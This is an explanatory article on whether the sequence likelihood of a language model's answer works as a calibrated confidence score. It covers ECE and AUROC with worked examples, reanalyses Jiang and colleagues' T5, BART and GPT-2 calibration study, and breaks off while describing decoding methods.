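# Sequence likelihood as confidence for short free-form answers from language models

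## Token probabilities, correct answers and calibration

Sequence likelihood is the probability that a language model assigns to a particular string of text, given the text before it. When the string is the model's own answer to a question, researchers often treat that probability as a measure of confidence that the answer is right. Obtaining it takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes it while generating the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, call it the only confidence signal that exists by construction. A model states its confidence in words only if someone prompts it to.

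Short free-form answers are the simplest kind of open-ended text to score by sequence likelihood. Each is a word, name, number or phrase that the model writes itself instead of choosing from a list.

### From tokens to the probability of an answer

A language model predicts the next token from the text so far. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines tokens as words or parts of words. Most common English words take one token each, but tokens tend to be smaller in other languages. The textbook's German example, the title of a paper by Einstein, has 12 words and 27 tokens.

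At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one, called the next-token distribution. In a toy example from Jurafsky and Martin with a vocabulary of four words, the next word after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The system picks one token, adds it to the text, and computes a new distribution for the next position.

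The chain rule of probability combines these steps into one number for the whole answer. Write x for the prompt, y for the answer and y₁, y₂, … yₙ for its tokens:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A model asked who wrote *The Origin of Species* might answer "Charles Darwin" in three tokens: "Charles", "Darwin" and a marker that ends the answer. If "Charles" has probability 0.80, "Darwin" 0.95 after "Charles", and the end marker 0.90 after both, the raw sequence probability is their product, 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.684. Leaving out the end marker gives 0.76, the probability that the answer begins with "Charles Darwin".

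Software usually works with logarithms, since a product of many small numbers soon becomes too small to store accurately. The three logarithms here are −0.22, −0.05 and −0.11, and their sum, −0.38, is the sequence log-likelihood. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) notes that some vendors, including OpenAI and DeepSeek, return token log-probabilities ("logprobs") on request. No token probability can exceed one, so extra tokens never raise the product. Many researchers therefore use a length-normalized version, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.88 here.

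The rule for picking tokens is called decoding. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often after a temperature setting has sharpened or flattened them. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59. Beam search extends several partial answers at once and keeps those with the highest products of token probabilities so far, so it can find a string that is more probable as a whole than the greedy one.

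Decoding can make the chance of seeing an answer differ from its computed likelihood. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) lists temperature, length penalties and discarding improbable tokens before sampling among the reasons for this mismatch. Greedy decoding is the extreme case because it produces the same answer on every run, even if the model gives that string a probability of only 0.30.

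### Two different events

The 0.684 above is the probability that the model, sampling from its unmodified distribution, writes exactly this string. A user wants the probability that the answer is correct, but the chain rule calculation does not take correctness into account.

*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematical question answering, uses separate notation for sequence likelihood and confidence. Sequence likelihood is P(y | x). Confidence is the probability that the answer contained in the response matches the true answer, given the question and the response. Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Confidence over Time*. They use a function that returns 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and a confidence score should estimate the probability that the function returns 1.

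The two probabilities can differ in either direction. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If each string had probability 0.30, the model would name Paris nine times in ten, yet no string would score above 0.30. For this reason, *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) describes sequence probability as confidence in a claim's wording rather than in the claim itself.

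Conversely, a model that has learned a common mistake from its training text might put 0.70 on "Sydney" as the capital of Australia. Reasoning written before the answer can have a similar effect. After an arithmetic error, the tokens of the wrong total may get probabilities close to 1 because they fit the faulty steps.

If the system samples, chance affects which string it produces for a question, but "Charles Darwin" is the right answer on every run. "70% likely to be correct" therefore has to refer to a group of answers, such as all the answers that received the same score.

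Using sequence likelihood as confidence treats the probability that a model generates an answer as if it were the probability that the answer is correct. There is some reason to expect the two to be related, because models learn from a great deal of text in which answers follow questions. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, this makes answers high-probability continuations. How closely the two probabilities are related has to be measured. *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood* (2024) notes that the score preserves the model's own ranking of possible strings, but that this does not make it a good measure of confidence.

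### Three question formats

How far the two events come apart depends partly on the form of the question.

With lettered options, the prompt lists possible answers and the model replies with a letter. In one question that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce from the MMLU test set, the model has to choose what the Python expression "a" + "ab" returns from four options, and the correct reply is B. The whole response is a single token, so its probability isn't split among different wordings. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) used a variant that displays the letters but scores the text of each option, so "multiple choice" can refer to two different measurements.

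In extraction, the answer has to be a span of words from a passage supplied with the question. Every span is in principle a candidate, but scoring them all would take too much computation, so Jiang and colleagues kept a manageable set of promising ones. In one of their examples, about civil disobedience, the candidates include "public official", "public officials", "head of government" and "head of government of a country". The candidates overlap, and near-duplicates split the probability, but the passage still limits what can count as an answer.

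A short free-form question comes with neither answer options nor a passage to copy from. The *Origin of Species* question is an example if it is asked on its own. The model may write "Darwin", "Charles Darwin", "Charles R. Darwin" or anything else, and a person or a program then has to decide which strings count as correct.

### Calibration and discrimination

A score is calibrated if, among the answers that receive confidence p, a fraction p is correct:

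P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

Of the answers given 70% confidence, 70% should be right. Few answers share exactly the same score, so evaluators group them into bins of similar confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) compares the average confidence in each bin, conf(Bₘ), with the share of correct answers there, acc(Bₘ), and weights the gap by the number of answers in the bin, |Bₘ|, out of N in total:

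ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Zero is a perfect result, although the value depends on how the evaluator draws the bins.

Discrimination is a separate property. It is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its numerical values. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of right answers that score above a threshold against the share of wrong answers that do, for every possible threshold. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the area as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the probability of winning that bet. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

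The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Resolution measures how far accuracy varies between confidence levels, and uncertainty depends only on the overall share of right answers.

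Ten invented answers, ordered by score, show how far calibration and discrimination can diverge:

| Answer | Score | Correct? | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | yes | 0.4–0.6 |
| 2 | 0.50 | yes | 0.4–0.6 |
| 3 | 0.46 | yes | 0.4–0.6 |
| 4 | 0.38 | yes | 0.2–0.4 |
| 5 | 0.34 | yes | 0.2–0.4 |
| 6 | 0.30 | no | 0.2–0.4 |
| 7 | 0.26 | yes | 0.2–0.4 |
| 8 | 0.22 | yes | 0.2–0.4 |
| 9 | 0.14 | no | 0–0.2 |
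| 10 | 0.06 | no | 0–0.2 |

The top bin has an average score of 0.50 and all three answers are right, so the gap is 0.50. The middle bin averages 0.30 with four of five right, which is also a gap of 0.50. The bottom bin averages 0.10 with none right, a gap of 0.10. So ECE = 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.42, which is very poor calibration. Taken at face value, the scores imply about three right answers in ten, but seven are right.

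The ranking is still good. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 right-wrong pairs, and the right answer has the higher score in 19 of them. The two exceptions are answer 6 paired with answer 7 and with answer 8. The AUROC is therefore 19/21, or about 0.90.

Adding 0.3 to every score doesn't change their order, so AUROC stays at 0.90, while ECE falls to 0.18. Replacing all ten scores with 0.70, the overall accuracy, reduces ECE to zero and AUROC to 0.5. The scores are then perfectly calibrated on this set but useless for finding the errors. The constant also has a better (lower) Brier score than the original scores, 0.21 against 0.28, because the original scores are so far off in scale that their good ranking doesn't make up for it.

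Real models show both patterns. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took confidence from output probabilities on classification tasks and from the models' assessments of their own answers on generation tasks. Across several model families, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones well, but ECE was high. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found a result closer to the constant-score case. Its verbal, behavioral and internal signals had ECE values of 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, which are too close to rank. Yet the behavioral signal had more than twice the resolution of the verbal one. Each signal's pooled ECE came from a different set of questions, which weakens the comparison somewhat. Still, a low ECE alone is little evidence that a score can be used to pick out mistakes.

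### What a usable confidence is for

When a usable confidence score is low, a system can decline to answer, send the question to a person, or show the answer with a warning. Jiang and colleagues had healthcare and finance in mind, where a mistaken answer can do serious harm. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense compare two models that are both right 90% of the time. If only one model's confidence tracks its correctness, its users get some warning about the 10% of answers that are wrong, while the second model's errors look just like its correct answers.

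A warning that reads "70% likely to be correct" needs calibration, but declining and referring depend mainly on ranking, provided that someone has graded enough answers to choose a threshold. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), on the automatic marking of student answers, measures this as coverage, the share of cases that a system can handle alone while its accuracy stays above a target.

Researchers differ over whether calibration or ranking should come first. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC harder to interpret and less useful in deployment than a measure of calibration. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because the signals it studies may rank answers well even when their scale is distorted. For sequence likelihood, ranking seems the safer starting point. Graded examples can often correct a bad scale, as adding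 0.3 partly did above, but no rescaling that preserves the order can improve a poor ranking.

Even a well-calibrated confidence signal can force a system to withhold many correct answers if it separates them poorly from incorrect ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulated a well-calibrated signal with an AUROC of 0.71, in line with the average in the literature it reviewed. To cut the error rate from 25% to 5%, the simulated system had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. This share fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, far above that of any published method for knowledge-intensive questions.

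## The early finding on T5, BART and GPT-2

Jiang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Bosch Research, posted an early study of calibration in text-generating models in December 2020 and published it in the *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in September 2021. They asked whether the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 are well calibrated on question answering, and in the abstract they answered with "a relatively emphatic no". In their experiments, the models chose among lists of candidate answers, and the confidence score depended on the list. Some later papers nevertheless cite the result as a finding about answers that models write freely.

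Most earlier work on calibration in language processing used models such as BERT, which turn a text into numbers that a separate classifier uses to categorize it. Jiang and colleagues wanted to test the language model itself as the source of answers, so they converted every dataset to a text-in, text-out format and computed the probability of each candidate answer with the chain rule.

Jiang and colleagues' main model was T5, from Google, which learned from web text by filling in masked tokens. They also tested BART, from Facebook, and GPT-2, from OpenAI, which predicts the next token. They tested all three both off the shelf and fine-tuned for question answering. The fine-tuned T5 was UnifiedQA, which other researchers had trained further on many question-answering datasets, and they gave BART and GPT-2 the same kind of further training. The off-the-shelf and fine-tuned models gave quite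 different results, so the statement "T5 is poorly calibrated" is ambiguous unless it specifies the version.

### Candidate-normalized probability

The confidence score in the study is the candidate-normalized probability. It is the raw sequence probability of one candidate divided by the sum of the raw sequence probabilities of all candidates on the list C:

P_C(y | x) = P(y | x) / Σ P(y′ | x), summing over every y′ in C

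Suppose a model is asked who wrote *The Origin of Species* and is given three options. It assigns a raw probability of 0.030 to "Charles Darwin", 0.008 to "Alfred Russel Wallace" and 0.002 to "Thomas Huxley". Dividing each by their total, 0.040, gives candidate-normalized probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. This calculation ignores the other 96% of the model's probability, which is on strings outside the list.

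The score therefore depends on the list as well as on the answer. If the question had left out Wallace, Darwin's score would rise to 0.94 with no change in the raw probabilities. The candidates are different strings, so their raw probabilities cannot add up to more than one, and dividing by the total can only raise a score or leave it the same. A model that has learned the multiple-choice format probably puts most of its probability on the listed options, which keeps the raw and normalized scores close. There is less reason to expect this from an off-the-shelf model.

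For multiple choice, the candidates were the texts of the options. In one example, the question was which process produces oxygen and sugar, and the model gave "respiration" a score of 1.00 and "photosynthesis" a score of 0.00, both rounded.

For extraction, Jiang and colleagues describe in the journal text how they picked the candidate spans:

1. Compute the model's probabilities for the first token of the answer, ruling out every token that does not occur in the passage.
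2. Keep the most probable first tokens (ten, in the experiments) and find each place where they occur in the passage.
3. From each of these places, compute the probability of every continuation up to a maximum length, for instance 20 tokens.
4. Keep the most probable spans (five, in the experiments) as the candidate list.

The scores of the five spans were then normalized in the same way as those of multiple-choice options, so they add up to one even when every span is wrong. The preprint by Jiang and colleagues describes a somewhat different procedure, in which a beam search produces the candidates and the correct answer is added if the search missed it. This step requires knowing the correct answer, so it cannot be done outside an experiment.

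In both formats, accuracy is the share of questions on which the correct candidate has the highest probability on the list.

### Calibration error over every candidate

Jiang and colleagues binned the confidence scores of every candidate answer, whereas calibration studies usually use only the score of the answer the model chose. A question with four options therefore contributed four scores, each checked against whether that option was correct.

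In a hypothetical case, a model answers 100 questions with four options each. It always assigns a probability of 0.97 to its top option and 0.01 to each of the other three, and its top option is correct 70 times.

| Candidates | Number | Average score | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 100 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Not chosen | 300 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

With only the chosen answers in the bins, ECE is 0.27. With all 400 candidates, it is 0.25 × 0.27 + 0.75 × 0.09 = 0.135, half as much, even though the model and its answers are the same.

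The halving follows from the length of the list. If each list has k candidates, exactly one of them correct, and the model's scores follow this simple pattern, then ECE over all candidates is 2/k times the gap for the chosen answers. The two figures are equal with two candidates, and with five the all-candidate ECE is 40% of the gap for the chosen answers. Real scores vary from question to question, so the relation is only approximate. Even so, an ECE of 0.10 from this study is not comparable with an ECE of 0.10 from a study that scores one answer per question, and this study's own figures are hard to compare between lists of different lengths.

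Pooling all candidates also removes any overall overconfidence if each list contains exactly one correct answer. The scores on each list add up to one, so average confidence equals average accuracy whatever the model does. ECE then measures only whether scores are too extreme, with high scores too high and low scores too low. A model that gives each of four options 0.25 gets an ECE of zero, like the constant score of 0.70 in the ten-answer example.

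### Results for off-the-shelf and fine-tuned models

Jiang and colleagues tested the models on three groups of questions. The main multiple-choice group included MCTest (questions about short stories), SIQA (social situations) and RACE (English comprehension). The harder multiple-choice group was the collection now known as MMLU, which covers many subjects. The extraction group included SQuAD 2, whose passages come from Wikipedia. The table gives accuracy and then ECE for each group, with a dash where they reported no result.

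| Model | Multiple choice | Harder test | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B, off the shelf | 0.313 / 0.231 | 0.268 / 0.248 | 0.191 / 0.166 |
| UnifiedQA-3B (fine-tuned T5) | 0.769 / 0.095 | 0.437 / 0.222 | 0.401 / 0.114 |
| T5-11B, off the shelf | 0.359 / 0.206 | 0.274 / 0.235 | – |
| UnifiedQA-11B (fine-tuned T5) | 0.816 / 0.067 | 0.479 / 0.175 | – |
| BART, off the shelf | 0.295 / 0.225 | – | – |
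| BART, fine-tuned | 0.662 / 0.166 | – | – |
| GPT-2 large, off the shelf | 0.272 / 0.244 | – | – |
| GPT-2 large, fine-tuned | 0.414 / 0.243 | – | – |

The off-the-shelf models could hardly do the task. On the harder test, T5-3B got 26.8% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. It was poorly calibrated because it gave some candidates much higher scores than others even though its accuracy was close to chance. This is a real failure, but it is not very relevant to whether a competent model's probabilities are informative.

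UnifiedQA-3B is the better test. On the main multiple-choice group, its ECE of 0.095 was less than half that of T5-3B, and its accuracy was more than twice as high. The "emphatic no" seems most deserved on the harder test questions, where UnifiedQA-3B was right 44% of the time and had an ECE of 0.222. A model with the same accuracy that put all its probability on one of four options would have an ECE of about 0.28. Under the simple pattern in the invented case, UnifiedQA-3B's ECE would correspond to an average confidence of about 0.88 in its chosen answers. This conversion is rough, but it fits the scores that Jiang and colleagues plotted, in which most candidates got a confidence close to 0 or 1.

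Fine-tuning on questions helped the models in different ways. BART's accuracy more than doubled and its ECE fell by about a quarter. GPT-2 large's accuracy rose from 27.2% to 41.4%, but its ECE barely changed.

Larger models did better on both measures, but earlier research on image classifiers had found that large modern networks were less well calibrated than small old ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the training data. Image classifiers learned from a small dataset, whereas language models had enough text for a bigger model to use its capacity to learn more facts. The experiment compares only two sizes of one model family, so it is weak evidence for a general trend.

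Calibration looks better on extraction than on the harder test, with an ECE of 0.114 against 0.222 at similar accuracy. Part of this difference may come from the longer list, since five candidates dilute the error more than four. The probability was also spread more evenly over the candidates on extraction, with an average entropy of 0.40, compared with 0.13 on the main multiple-choice group.

### Repairs to the scores

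Most of the study is about improving calibration. Jiang and colleagues tried two ways of retraining the model and four methods that leave its parameters unchanged. They fitted these on one set of datasets and tested them on others, so the methods had to work on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

UnifiedQA had learned by maximum likelihood, which raises the probability of the correct answer string relative to all other strings that the model could write. The retraining compared only the candidates on the list. In the softmax version, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the correct candidate's share of the list, so the loss falls as that share approaches one. The margin version compares the correct candidate y with each wrong candidate y′:

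loss = Σ max(0, m + s(y′) − s(y)), summing over the wrong candidates

Here s is the sequence log-likelihood and m is a fixed margin. Once the correct answer leads a wrong one by at least m, that pair adds nothing to the loss, so the model has no reason to push the scores further apart. The softmax loss never quite reaches zero and keeps rewarding more extreme scores. This may be why the margin version gave the lower ECE on both multiple-choice groups, though Jiang and colleagues did not test the explanation. (Their preprint defines s as the average log-probability per token, which removes some of the advantage of short answers. The journal text uses the sum.)

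Temperature scaling works on the finished scores. It raises each candidate's probability to the power 1/τ and normalizes again:

P_τ(y | x) = P(y | x)^(1/τ) / Σ P(y′ | x)^(1/τ)

This is the same operation as the temperature setting in sampling, applied to whole candidate answers instead of single tokens. A temperature τ above one flattens the scores. With τ = 1.35, for example, candidate scores of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 become 0.82, 0.14 and 0.05. The candidates stay in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change.

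The decision-tree method predicts whether a candidate answer is correct using its original score, the entropy of the scores on the candidate list, the lengths of the question and the answer, and the probability the model assigns to the question text. An improbable question might come from a kind of text on which the model has had little training.

Paraphrasing deals with sensitivity to wording. One multiple-choice question describes Addison, who has practised for months for a driving exam, and the correct option is "devoted". The model gave "devoted" 0.04, but it gave "dedicated" 0.94, "dedication" 0.39 and "commitment" 0.11. To find such variants, Jiang and colleagues translated each candidate into German and back, with ten translations in each direction, and kept the five most frequent results. They then added up the probabilities of the variants and normalized over the list. (The four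 published values add up to 1.48, which is impossible for raw probabilities of different strings after the same prompt. They may be normalized scores, each computed with a different wording on the list.)

The last method retrieves the most relevant Wikipedia article and adds its opening sentences to the question to give the model more evidence when it scores the candidates.

The table gives the ECE of UnifiedQA-3B after each repair. Rows that start with a plus sign show a method added to the margin-trained model for the multiple-choice groups, and to the original UnifiedQA model for extraction.

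| Repair | Multiple choice | Harder test | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.095 | 0.222 | 0.114 |
| Softmax training | 0.065 | 0.161 | 0.110 |
| Margin training | 0.057 | 0.144 | 0.112 |
| + temperature | 0.049 | 0.075 | 0.107 |
| + decision trees | 0.055 | 0.088 | 0.103 |
| + paraphrases | 0.051 | 0.122 | 0.114 |
| + retrieved text | 0.051 | 0.130 | 0.110 |
| + temperature, paraphrases and retrieved text | 0.044 | 0.079 | 0.104 |

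The main result is the fall from 0.095 to 0.044 on multiple choice, a reduction of just over half. Margin training accounts for 0.038 of the 0.051 drop, and the other three methods together account for the rest. Combining the four methods also lowered accuracy from 0.769 to 0.748, apparently because of the retrieved text, which on its own lowered it to 0.744.

Temperature scaling, the simplest of these methods, gave a slightly lower ECE than the full combination on the harder test, on BART (0.064 against 0.065) and on GPT-2 large (0.067 against 0.069). With BART, the combination also reduced accuracy from 0.632 to 0.591, while temperature scaling did not change it. For the 11-billion-parameter UnifiedQA model, margin training alone lowered multiple-choice ECE from 0.067 to 0.034, and temperature scaling then raised it slightly to 0.036.

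Paraphrasing helped mainly with short questions. Jiang and colleagues counted a candidate answer as improved if it was correct and its confidence rose by 20%, or if it was wrong and its confidence fell by 20%. The average question length was 187 for improved candidates and 320 for candidates whose confidence stayed the same. Using more paraphrases also helped, but there was little further gain after ten.

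None of the methods improved calibration much on extraction, where the best ECE was 0.103. Jiang and colleagues suggest that candidates the model itself found in a passage are harder to calibrate than options people wrote. For example, "head of government" and "head of government of a country", which appeared on the same list, are much harder to tell apart than "respiration" and "photosynthesis". If they are right, the methods helped least in the format closest to free-form answers.

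### The temperature that was too large

With all the repairs combined, high scores on the main multiple-choice group went from too high to too low. Jiang and colleagues suspected the temperature, which they had fitted on the training datasets at 1.35. As a check, they fitted another directly on the test datasets, which no real user could do, and got 1.13. With this oracle temperature, accuracy matched confidence almost exactly.

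In the example with three candidates, a temperature of 1.13 lowers the top score from 0.90 to 0.87, while 1.35 lowers it to 0.82. This difference of five percentage points is large for a correction meant to make the score believable.

The oracle result also fits poorly with another claim in the paper, that the original probabilities were "barely being correlated" with correctness. A temperature mostly stretches or compresses scores, so it could not have matched confidence to accuracy if the scores had contained hardly any information about which candidates were right. Margin training and the other repairs had already changed the scores by then, so the result does not show how informative the original scores were. But Jiang and colleagues reported no AUROC or other measure of discrimination, and ECE alone cannot support a claim about correlation.

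Later work has found similar problems with transfer. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* tested corrections fitted on graded answers to mathematical questions, using open models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. One of these corrections, isotonic regression, often reduced calibration error on the same dataset with only about 50 examples. Corrections were less reliable when applied to another dataset or model, and success in one direction did not guarantee success in the other.

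*Re-Examining Calibration* (2022) raises a more basic objection to temperature scaling. A higher temperature lowers confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones. ECE can still fall sharply, because it compares average confidence with average accuracy within each bin. The ECE reductions for T5, BART and GPT-2 therefore do not show that their scores became better at identifying individual mistakes.

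### The footnote on free-form answers

In their second footnote, Jiang and colleagues say they considered datasets of free-form questions, where the answer can be any text, but found it hard to judge whether the generated outputs were correct, since a paraphrase of a correct answer is also correct. They left these datasets out of the results and called the evaluation problem "an enticing direction for future work".

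They named grading as the obstacle, but the score would also have been a problem. A free-form question has no candidate list C, so the denominator of the candidate-normalized probability is undefined. A researcher could build a list by sampling answers from the model, but would then have to decide how many to sample and whether "Darwin" and "Charles Darwin" are the same answer. Without a list, the researcher is left with the raw sequence probability or some variant of it, and the study did not measure the calibration of any of these.

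The earlier study's result for the normalized score also does not necessarily hold for the raw score. Candidate normalization never lowers a score and can raise it greatly, as it did from 0.030 to 0.75 in the Darwin example, so the normalized score can be overconfident while the raw score is underconfident. Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025) observe in *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation* that a confident model may divide its probability among several valid answers, as in the "Paris" example. They worked with BART and Flan-T5, an instruction-trained relative of T5, so the point applies to close relatives of the models in the earlier study.

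The age of the models also limits the finding. None of them had been trained on instructions and human preferences, as modern assistants are. The study measured ECE for a few models from 2019 and 2020 on particular lists, and there is little reason to treat those values as estimates for current systems.

### How later papers cite the study

Some citations accurately reflect what Jiang and colleagues did. *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) cites them for the decision-tree method and for paraphrasing through translation. The survey lists the decision trees under methods for discriminative models, which choose among given categories. This placement is sensible because Jiang and colleagues used text generators to choose among given answers.

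Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense are less exact. They describe sequence probability, often length-normalized, as the natural extension of classifier confidence to generated text, and cite the study as one of those that began this line of research. The study did compute sequence probabilities, but its confidence score divided them by the total for the list. It reports no results for length-normalized probability.

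*When to Read Documents or QA History* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2023) cites the study of T5, BART and GPT-2, together with one on machine translation, as evidence that the sequence likelihood of question-answering models is often miscalibrated or overconfident. This reading of the study needs correcting. The paper's own system generates an answer token by token after reading retrieved passages and uses length-normalized probability as its baseline confidence, so both its task and its score differ from the study's.

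Lee and colleagues' claim may still be true of their system, and they have better evidence for it than the citation. They trained T5 models on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. As training went on, the average likelihood that a model assigned to its answers rose for both right and wrong answers, and the gap between the two averages shrank. They suggest that maximum-likelihood training partly causes this, because it raises the probability of the reference answer even when the retrieved passages don't contain enough information to answer the question.

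Researchers have since found ways around the grading problem described in the footnote. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) tested five commercial models on three sets of questions, including the short factual questions of SimpleQA. It collected 50 responses to each question, had a language model group them by meaning, so that "Darwin" and "Charles Darwin" can count as the same answer, and graded each response against a reference answer. One of its confidence scores is the share of the 50 responses that fall into the largest group, which requires no token probabilities. Grading by meaning makes it possible to test calibration on free-form answers, but testing sequence likelihood still requires the probabilities of the strings the model wrote.

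## The raw probability of the whole answer

When there is no list of candidate answers, the simplest score for a free-form answer is its raw sequence probability. If the system samples at temperature 1 and discards no tokens, this score is the chance that it writes exactly that answer and then stops. If an answer scores 0.30, about 30 of 100 new samples should match it word for word.

### The end marker and optional words

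The probability of a whole answer includes the probability of the end marker, the token that the model produces when it stops. Suppose a user asks which engineer gave his name to the unit of power. The model answers "James Watt" with probability 0.3 and "James Joule" with probability 0.2, and it never gives any other answer that begins with "James". The token "James" therefore has probability 0.5. A program that leaves out the end marker would score the bare string "James" at 0.5, higher than either full name. But the model never stops after "James", so the end marker has probability zero there and the correct score is 0.5 × 0 = 0.

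Without the end marker, scores can add up to more than one. "James", "James Watt" and "James Joule" already total 1.0, even though half of the model's probability is on answers that start differently. A token limit causes the same problem if it cuts an answer off. Some systems stop at a line break instead of a special marker, and for them the product should include the probability of the line break.

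When the end marker is counted, a model that often adds an explanation after the name gives the bare name a low score whether or not it is right, because the marker has a low probability at that point.

Optional words at the start have a similar effect. Suppose another model opens with "The answer is" 20% of the time, and names James Watt 90% of the time whether or not it uses that opening. Ignoring the end marker, "James Watt" scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and "The answer is James Watt" scores 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The second score is a quarter of the first, even though the two answers are equally right.

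Longer answers score lower even when every token is easy to predict. If each token has probability 0.95, a two-token answer scores 0.90 and a twenty-token answer scores 0.36. A correct book title can therefore score well below a correct surname.

A model may answer one question with a full sentence and the next with a bare name, so optional words can lower some scores more than others. This harms the ranking of answers as well as calibration. If optional words had the same probability for every question, they would multiply every score by the same factor, which would harm calibration but leave the ranking unchanged.

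### Three ways in which likelier answers could be better

The claim that likelier answers are more often right can refer to three different comparisons:

- **Between questions.** Is an answer that scores 0.60 right more often than an answer to a different question that scores 0.20?
- **Between answers to one question.** If the model answers the same question several times, are the likelier answers more often right?
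- **Between decoding settings.** Does accuracy rise when the system looks for likelier strings?

A system that declines to answer when its score is low relies on comparing scores across questions, while one that generates several answers to a question and keeps the most likely one compares scores among those answers.

The first relationship can hold without the others. Suppose a model's solutions to an easy problem have log-likelihoods around −20 and 90% of them are right, while its solutions to a hard problem have log-likelihoods around −60 and 30% are right. Suppose also that likelihood is unrelated to correctness within each problem. The score separates the easy problem from the hard one very well, but picking the likeliest solution to either problem doesn't improve accuracy.

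Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, studied all three comparisons. They tested base and post-trained versions of four Qwen3 models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters), two Qwen2.5 models and Olmo 3. (The paper lists 14 models in all, but gives the total as 14 in one place and 12 in another.) They compared eight decoding methods on up to 500 prompts from each of six benchmarks: MATH500 (mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (three of its subjects), MedQA (medical exams), HumanEval (programming) and IFEval (following instructions).

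None of these benchmarks tests short free-form answers. GPQA, MMLU and MedQA have lettered answer choices, and the prompts for these three and for MATH500 call for step-by-step reasoning. Responses could be up to 3,072 tokens long, so their likelihood mostly reflects the reasoning before the answer.

#### Between questions

For each combination of model, benchmark and decoding method, Zenn and Geiping sorted the answers by log-likelihood into ten equal-sized bins and computed the correlation between average log-likelihood and accuracy across the bins. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and one of the decoding methods, the correlation was nearly perfect on MATH500, weaker but positive on four other benchmarks, and negative on IFEval.

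The same pattern appeared with most decoding methods. The correlations depended on the benchmark and on whether the model was post-trained. Post-trained models had mostly positive correlations. Base models' correlations varied more and were negative on IFEval, often strongly. Zenn and Geiping suggest that base models may have seen few instructions in training, or that a likely continuation may break the formatting rules in the prompt.

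A binned correlation can make a weak signal look strong, because averaging within bins removes most of the noise. If accuracy rose evenly from 55% in the lowest bin to 64% in the highest, the correlation would be 1, but the AUROC would be only about 0.53. Zenn and Geiping also computed rank correlations on individual answers, which showed the same pattern but were less extreme. Dividing the log-likelihoods by length changed these rank correlations little.

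The relationship was stronger where the model was more accurate. Across all benchmarks and methods, its strength correlated with accuracy at 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. Likelihood may therefore be least informative on the tasks where the model makes the most mistakes. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, a study of 15 chat models on multiple-choice questions, found that the probability of the chosen option also predicted correctness better in models that were better at the task. However, a model's accuracy did not correlate with its calibration error.

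Zenn and Geiping were somewhat surprised that post-trained models did so well, since researchers usually consider base models better calibrated. But the two findings are compatible because a correlation does not measure calibration.

#### Between answers to one question

To compare answers to the same question, Zenn and Geiping sampled 32 responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.25 and computed the rank correlation between likelihood and correctness for each prompt. The correlations were spread evenly around zero, and only MATH500 had a positive average. They tended to be higher for prompts that the model usually answered correctly, but with much overlap.

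A voting experiment gave a similar result. In self-consistency, a system samples several responses and chooses the most common final answer. With ordinary low-temperature samples, weighting the votes by sequence probability was often less accurate than counting them equally.

This result may not carry over to short answers. Two correct solutions to a mathematics problem can differ in dozens of words that affect the likelihood but not the result. The likelihood of a two-word answer depends mostly on the name itself, so it could be more closely related to correctness. Sampling at a low temperature also narrows the range of likelihoods, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

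#### Between decoding settings

Several decoding methods look for likelier strings. Best-of-N, as Zenn and Geiping use it, draws N responses and keeps the most probable. Power sampling raises the probability of each whole string to a power α greater than one and normalizes again:

P_α(y | x) = P(y | x)^α / Σ P(y′ | x)^α, summing over every possible string y′

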